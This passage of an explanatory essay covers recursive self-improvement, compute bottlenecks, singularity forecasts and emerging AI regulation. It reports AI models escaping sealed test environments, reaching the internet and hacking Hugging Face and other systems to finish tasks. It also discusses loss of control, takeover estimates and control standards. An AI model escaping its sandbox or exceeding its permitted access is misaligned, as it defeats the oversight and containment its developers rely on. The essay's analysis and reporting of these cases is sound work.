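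On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was speaking to the *Financial Times*. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI systems help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs on its own.

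Both accounts can be true. AI can do a large part of the work on every new model while the rate of progress stays the same, because the work keeps getting harder. The research behind Moore's law kept growing and was a major factor in better chips, but it didn't make them improve any faster. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a quicker release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth. Releasing more versions isn't the same as making faster progress.

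If the two accounts conflict, the October one deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend and is less flattering to the company. But it is six weeks older, and may be out of date if the feedback is strengthening as quickly as some of Anthropic's figures suggest.

### Chips, data and people

Companies can't speed up research indefinitely by adding thought alone. The most general obstacle, which Thorstad raises, is that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which examined industries from farming to semiconductors and found that steady growth takes more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same. But the calculation already includes this difficulty, which is one reason threefold growth in effort produces only threefold growth in efficiency. Using it to lower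 the 9% as well would count it twice.

A shortage of computing power would be another obstacle. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Millions of AI systems doing research could make rapid progress with existing chips if careful thought can replace experiments, but otherwise they will mostly be waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used AI companies' spending to study whether chips can replace researchers. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A company that can replace people with chips will therefore buy many more chips per person, while one that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on headcount, pay, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014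 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, a 1% fall in its relative price went with a 2.6% rise in the amount used per employee. This means computing power and researchers can easily substitute for each other, so an intelligence explosion on existing chips looks possible. They then counted the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment was becoming more expensive relative to wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. On this measure, the response to price was about zero, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. Growth to infinity would then be possible only if human researchers with fixed resources could have produced it without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

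Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data are too weak to support a firm conclusion. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power goes into experiments. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research computing was one-third of its training computing in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This almost fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second result badly wrong. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing that year for final training runs and 90% for everything else. The two estimates may define research and training differently, but the gap between them is large, and the bottleneck argument depends on this number more than on any other.

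There is stronger evidence that new algorithms need bigger computers to deliver their full benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that pretraining efficiency improves by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. So some of the best ideas help only when companies also use more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the lower of computing power and algorithmic quality. With computing power at 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 leaves it at 100.

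This may be partly due to habit. Researchers who expect a bigger computer next year have little reason to look for ideas that work best on the present one. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might look for different ideas and find them, as academic laboratories with small budgets already try to do. Until someone tests this, Gundlach's result is a good reason to expect a weaker feedback loop on fixed hardware, but it doesn't set a limit on how strong the loop could be.

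People can be the bottleneck too. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than engineers can review it, and staff have more ideas and half-built tools than the company can pursue. More automation will ease some of these limits. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier website failures. It would have missed the rest, which is presumably why people still review code.

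Any of these bottlenecks could make the acceleration brief. If AI could improve only one of the processes involved in training a model, progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the others. Data could cause a similar stall. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data, and a company can filter a body of text properly only once.

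Over longer periods, however, the supply of chips isn't fixed, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analyze how such feedback loops combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper whose method Cunningham and colleagues build on. Loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can be strong enough together. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up progress in its own field by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither field can accelerate by itself, since 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so they accelerate together.

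Cunningham and colleagues left these wider loops out of their estimate, partly because the loops take longer. This omission is the most important reason their result could be too low. The wider loops also make politics matter more, since people can block a data centre much more easily than an algorithm. American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

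### Work that a computer can check

Cunningham and colleagues also consider splitting capability, treated so far as a single number, into a narrow kind that helps improve algorithms and a broad kind that is useful for everything else. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research, so AI could get better at improving its own algorithms at an accelerating rate while its usefulness in hospitals or ministries grew slowly. They think this is the likelier form of acceleration in the near term, and that it would be strongest in software, games, mathematics and other work where a computer can quickly check the answer. In September 2026, they gave solutions to long-standing mathematical puzzles as an example of what people might see.

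On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic problem in logic grows exponentially with the problem's size. A computer had checked the proof line by line, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and said that one of its models had found the central algorithm without human input.

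These results make it very hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people have already thought of. They are less informative about whether AI research will accelerate. An AI looking for a proof can try many approaches and find out almost immediately whether each one works. Making training code faster is similar, which fits the 52-fold speed-up at Anthropic. But when an AI proposes a new language model design, someone has to train a model to find out whether the design is any good, and if Gundlach is right, training a small one may not be enough.

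The gains have been smaller in laboratory science. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the lab. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the biggest question for science funders is how to test the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Gains in the wider economy had been even smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, but the agents that changed programming didn't exist for most of that period.

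The boundary between narrow and broad work can also shift. An AI good only at improving algorithms might discover one that lets models learn from a few examples, as people do, which would help with almost everything. Narrow abilities can also have large effects themselves. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software. Flaws are easy to confirm once found, and the slow part is now getting people to fix them. A narrow acceleration could bring forward the deadline for defending computer networks by years without doing much to speed up the people who defend them.

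### The claim that nobody has observed it

El Louadi argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that the process Good described had not occurred once in the sixty years since Good's paper. According to El Louadi, experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and every major advance in the design of AI models had come from people.

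If self-improvement has to be sustained, open-ended and autonomous, the claim still held the following year. Anthropic, which has a commercial incentive to make its AI sound impressive, wrote in 2026 that AI could not yet fully design and develop its own successor. At Google DeepMind, 88% of code changes still involved a person, which also supports the claim, as does the estimate of 9%.

The claim was already out of date when El Louadi made it, at least in the weaker sense of AI helping to build better AI. Three months earlier, Whitfill and Wu had noted that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The gain was tiny, but it is recursive self-improvement in the ordinary sense. The statement that all the important ideas come from people has also become outdated, at least in mathematics.

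El Louadi's charts are weaker evidence than they appear. One shows steady progress since 2012, without acceleration. But El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in training computing power, using a formula from 2020, rather than from measured model performance, so it could not reflect better algorithms however quickly they arrived. Another chart shows research spending rising while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. METR's time horizon, which has no maximum, had been doubling every seven months and now doubles about every four, according to Anthropic. Companies greatly increased their spending on computing over the same period, so the faster doubling shows acceleration but not that the acceleration would sustain itself.

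The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence against one. The feedback can't begin until AI helps AI researchers, and as late as early 2025 studies disagreed about whether it helped programmers at all. For nearly all of that time, people who believed in an intelligence explosion and people who thought it impossible would both have expected to see no sign of one.

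## When is it expected, and has it already begun?

By December 2026, several prominent forecasters expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers within about a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said three times that the singularity was under way or about to begin. People have been predicting when the singularity will happen since the 1960s. Their dates differ widely, partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they are predicting different events.

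### The dates that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and none existed even at the end of 2026. The failed forecast suggests that he had no reliable way of estimating when one would arrive. It doesn't refute his argument about what such a machine would do, since he claimed only better-than-even odds.

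Vinge was more careful and named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did this because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" has no fixed end date if people keep repeating it.

His main evidence was the steady growth of computing power, which gives a date only if you know how much computing power a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected the gap might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes about 15 years to close and the second about 50. Computers would then match the brain's power in about 2007 or 2042, but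 someone would still have to write the software for a mind.

Vinge had expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s if the Singularity was not coming, but it kept rising. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by his original schedule. However, he called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome, so a nuclear war that prevented it would not have contradicted his prediction. The Singularity did not arrive before 2005, as he predicted, and his range has four years left.

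It is less clear what would count as the prediction coming true. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include people working very closely with computers, and he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed in 1993. If that combination counts, the event had already happened when he predicted it. If the event requires a machine that outperforms people without their help, it had not happened by the end of 2026.

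Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 but set the date of the Singularity at 2045. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the hardware produced by then would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why that number should mark the event, since the changes Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would already seem profound and disruptive enough.

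Kurzweil's sequel keeps the 2045 date for the Singularity but ties it to a different event. He now predicts that by then people will be able to connect their brains to AI and become a million times more intelligent. He expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and to become superintelligent during the 2030s, so superintelligence could arrive as much as fifteen years before the Singularity. If the singularity means the point when machines surpass people, Kurzweil's date is around 2029, which looked extreme when he published it in 2005 and is fairly ordinary now.

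### How the question changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was 2116.

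An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. The date researchers gave for machines doing every job should therefore be no later than the date they gave for machines beating people at every task, but it is 69 years later. People may picture a task as narrow and technical, and a job as involving judgement and dealing with other people. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when asked to estimate the chance for a given year.

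The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The 50% date for the question about tasks had moved from 2060 to 2047 in only a year, and the researchers answered in late 2023, before AI agents could do much useful programming.

Other forecasters have estimated when AI progress will speed up, rather than when AI will reach a particular ability. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029. AI experts gave it a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave it 8%. Neither figure is a forecast of superintelligence, because research could go three times as fast while people still led it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is closer to what Good had in mind, but a company might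 not let a system build its successor unsupervised even if it could. Clark sees models that outsiders don't, but his company also benefits if people believe his forecast.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has tried to make the events more definite. Its forecasts use three milestones:

- an *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software;
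- a *Superhuman AI Researcher* is AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI;
- a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These definitions are much clearer than "human-level" because they are based on what a company would give up rather than on intelligence. It is still hard to observe when they have been met, since no company is likely to face that exact choice. An Automated Coder could arrive months or years before a superintelligence, so dates for the two should not be averaged together.

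The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI could go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later clarified in a note that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance, were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028, and those of his colleagues in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

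A forecast's most likely year can come before its median when it has a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, the group's Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance only by October 2070. A headline could fairly quote any of these dates. All the group's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a treaty or law that slowed them would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

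### Three revisions in a year

Few forecasters have published their changes of mind as regularly as this group:

| Published | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

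The December forecasts came with a computer model of AI progress, but the group also considered cruder methods. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates revenue. The leading AI companies were taking in around $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this method some weight but noted that nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to AGI.

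The April revision came mostly from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Independently of the trend, Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what an Automated Coder must be able to do. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but a new Claude model impressed him enough to cut this to one year.

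By August the group preferred another method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers and subtract one to get the part that AI adds, which they assume doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

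Different estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers now, and of how quickly that gain is growing, move the projected date by two years. If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, and the gain over their unaided speed doubled every three and a half months, the same calculation would give May 2027. If they were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range in a METR study, and the gain doubled every five months, it would give May 2029. METR thought its range was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it.

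The group also compares its scenario with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same calculation puts the takeoff between August 2027 and December 2028. Progress might still be slower than this, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow before AI had taken over much of the research.

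### The report behind the November forecasts

In November the group's dates moved much further, as did those of several other people, mainly because of one study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers had unusually deep access to Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, although anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

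Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by that month. They estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although their August comparison had put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both findings can be true, because AI models could be less capable than the scenario predicted but help researchers more.

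Everyone in the group now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This was a drastic change for Lifland, who in August had put his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, at January 2030.

Most of the group's methods give dates in 2027. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try), with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up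 in May.

The agreement is weaker evidence because most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so an error in that data would shift their results together. But it does show that a date in 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since progress would only need to continue steadily at the faster pace.

An explosion does matter for the most extreme forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She points out that when research goes faster, the easy discoveries also run out faster, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. This supports her view that AI was already helping researchers a great deal, but it also means the acceleration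 could fade if AI's contribution stopped growing.

Others also revised their forecasts. In mid-November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the revisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

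These changes of mind should count for less than their number suggests, because so many were reactions to the same report. That report is a good reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weak basis for being confident about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own only a month earlier. But METR's researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and they saw far more evidence than the people who wrote the earlier estimates.

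Mowshowitz thinks that many people were catching up with things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He warns that they may be confusing several events, and lists six: AI with some particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, AI research without people, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Forecasters mostly give dates for particular abilities and for AI research without people. The point of no return matters most to anyone with a deadline, but there are hardly any forecasts of it. Mowshowitz thinks it is a realistic possibility, though unlikely, that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

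### Altman's announcements

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In AI circles, "takeoff" means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, as Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* Altman was referring to researchers using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." He conceded that AI was not yet rewriting its own code without people.

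Altman also predicted, correctly, that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights. But he describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards," which undermines the essay's opening announcement that the takeoff has started. An exponential looks that way from every point on it, so it has no special point where a takeoff could start, and if he is right about the curve, his announcement would have been just as accurate in 2015 or 1985.

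Thirteen months later, in July 2026, Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that the models were looking for material to help them complete the test. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, also wrote that "we are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about the incident and other recent advances.

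Then, in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The first and third announcements are compatible, because someone who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity. The second contradicts the third unless Altman changed what he meant by "singularity", which he may have done. ABC News took him to mean in July that AI could now improve itself, while in December he talked mostly about models becoming so much smarter than people that nobody could foresee what they would do. He also said that AI needed limits so that people could continue to understand and predict the future, which implies that they still can.

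### The replies

Riemer and Peter (2026), two researchers at the University of Sydney, reject the July claim outright in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They argue that a singularity requires machines that improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that today's AI does neither. Training fixes the billions of numbers inside a language model, and using the model doesn't change them. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it smarter, people have to train it again, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

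The description is accurate, but it rules out less than Riemer and Peter suppose. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and a model can help design its successor without altering itself. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them, but object that people start and run the whole process. That was a strong reply to Altman in July, but its strength depends on how much people contribute, and METR's report suggests that by October AI accounted for a good deal of the pace at Anthropic.

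Kahn's example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, falls between the two positions. The system repeatedly rewrote its own code and kept an archive of the versions that worked, and over 80 generations its score on a standard programming test rose from 20% to 50%. This is self-improvement in a fairly literal sense, but the system was rewriting the program that operates a language model. The model itself, which Riemer and Peter say is frozen, did not change, and the improvements still worked when researchers swapped in a different one.

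They also deny that humans and machines are on a single ladder of intelligence. AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. Chalmers tried to avoid this objection by replacing intelligence with specific abilities. The objection is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces the year machines became "smarter than us", but it would be little comfort if machines became better than people at research, persuasion and war while still failing at simple tasks.

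In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group gave a different reason for doubt. He said that escaping from the test environment would be part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The shutdown matters more than who set the task, because people can lose control of a machine that is pursuing the goal they gave it, if it does so in ways they can't stop. Jackson's criteria therefore require more than a loss of control. But as long as OpenAI can switch the models off, it hasn't lost control of them.

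By November, there was a stronger case than Altman's that the Singularity had begun. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists what happened in six days of that month. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about the difficulty of computation. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude had improved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved it. According to Yudkowsky, people had for decades named the hypothesis more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

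Stefan Bauschard argues that AI is producing new knowledge and that some of this knowledge goes into building better AI. The first claim is plainly true. His most relevant example of the second is a proof that OpenAI released in October about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. With the best earlier method, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplied the work by about 5.2, and the new result reduces this to about 4.8. Such results ignore fixed overheads, however, so the method might be faster only for matrices far larger than any AI system uses. A discovery about the mathematics behind AI doesn't necessarily make AI better, so METR's estimate is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than any of the proofs.

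Vinge anticipated this kind of dispute in his 2005 *Talk for Accelerating Change*, where he said that in a soft takeoff, which takes years, people might disagree about exactly when the transition began and ended. He had also written in 1993 that the idea would become commonplace as the event approached. Altman's remarks fit that prediction, but they could equally be explained by the idea having become good publicity.

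### What would settle it

If the singularity is growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, no observation could confirm that it had begun, because, as Ord showed, that depends on how the curve continues. Observation can only show that a predicted date was wrong. For example, the world's population was predicted to become infinite on 13 November 2026, and it did not.

If "singularity" means that machines are smarter than people, the test is whether the best experts in any field can still improve on what AI does alone over projects lasting months. If they couldn't in any field, it would hardly matter whether intelligence is a single scale. AI failed this test at the end of 2026. Companies were still paying human researchers to choose problems and check results, and Google DeepMind's staff were still steering or contributing to most of its code changes. A company might keep some researchers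 purely to supervise, so trials comparing AI's work with and without expert help would be better evidence.

Anthropic's safety policy contains something close to a test for runaway self-improvement. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI plausibly explains the difference. The company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already had. But a single doubling doesn't show that self-improvement is running away, since weaker feedback also raises the pace. The question would be settled if the rate kept rising through several measurements while spending on chips and staff grew no faster than before. METR could look for this by repeating its study during 2027. If the pace at Anthropic had fallen back by then, or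 if no Superhuman AI Researcher had appeared by the end of 2028 despite development continuing at full speed, the November forecasters would clearly have been wrong.

Unpredictability is harder to test. Altman couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, but few people who made confident predictions in 2017 about 2020 did well either, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The AI Futures Project's model assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that then happened. That is a real failure, but one surprise about one company's research doesn't show that forecasting in general has stopped working. A better sign would be a general collapse in forecasting, with people who have excellent records doing no better than guesswork on ordinary questions about the next year or two, such as which diseases will have a cure or how many people will have jobs.

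A sudden loss of control could be the easiest to recognise, because somebody would try to stop an AI system and fail. In July, OpenAI tried and succeeded, which shows that it could control those two models on that occasion. A gradual loss of control would be much harder to detect this way. Hospitals, banks and armies could come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody would be willing to switch it off, so there would be no failed attempt to observe.

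## What has been proposed or done to meet the deadline or postpone it?

People who expect a singularity can either finish the necessary work sooner or try to delay the singularity. By early December 2026, governments had mostly tried the first. Several laws required AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and some authorities could keep a dangerous model off the market. But none of these laws limited how quickly a company could use AI to build better AI. Efforts to slow development consisted of voluntary delays, unpassed bills, and a research institute's draft treaty.

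### What the law already requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law that also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

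*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws should help people learn from failures they survive, but they help much less if nobody can correct the first serious failure.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because AI agents at both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.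 Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the exemption leaves a serious gap, because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, using export controls rather than a new law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

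The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained no dates at first. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December each company agreed to hire an outside safety auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

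### Three bills and a hotline

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would replace these arrangements with a permanent regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator would set up tests for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

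The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release, closing the gap that worries people in the European law. It is the only one of the three that deals directly with self-improvement. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

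None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, who include the Republican Celeste Maloy, stress civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose an immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new Congress may be friendlier because Democrats will control both houses (Parekh, 2026), but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

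The talks between the United States and China have produced less. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other, but it doesn't require either to slow its AI development.

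### From a letter to a waiting period

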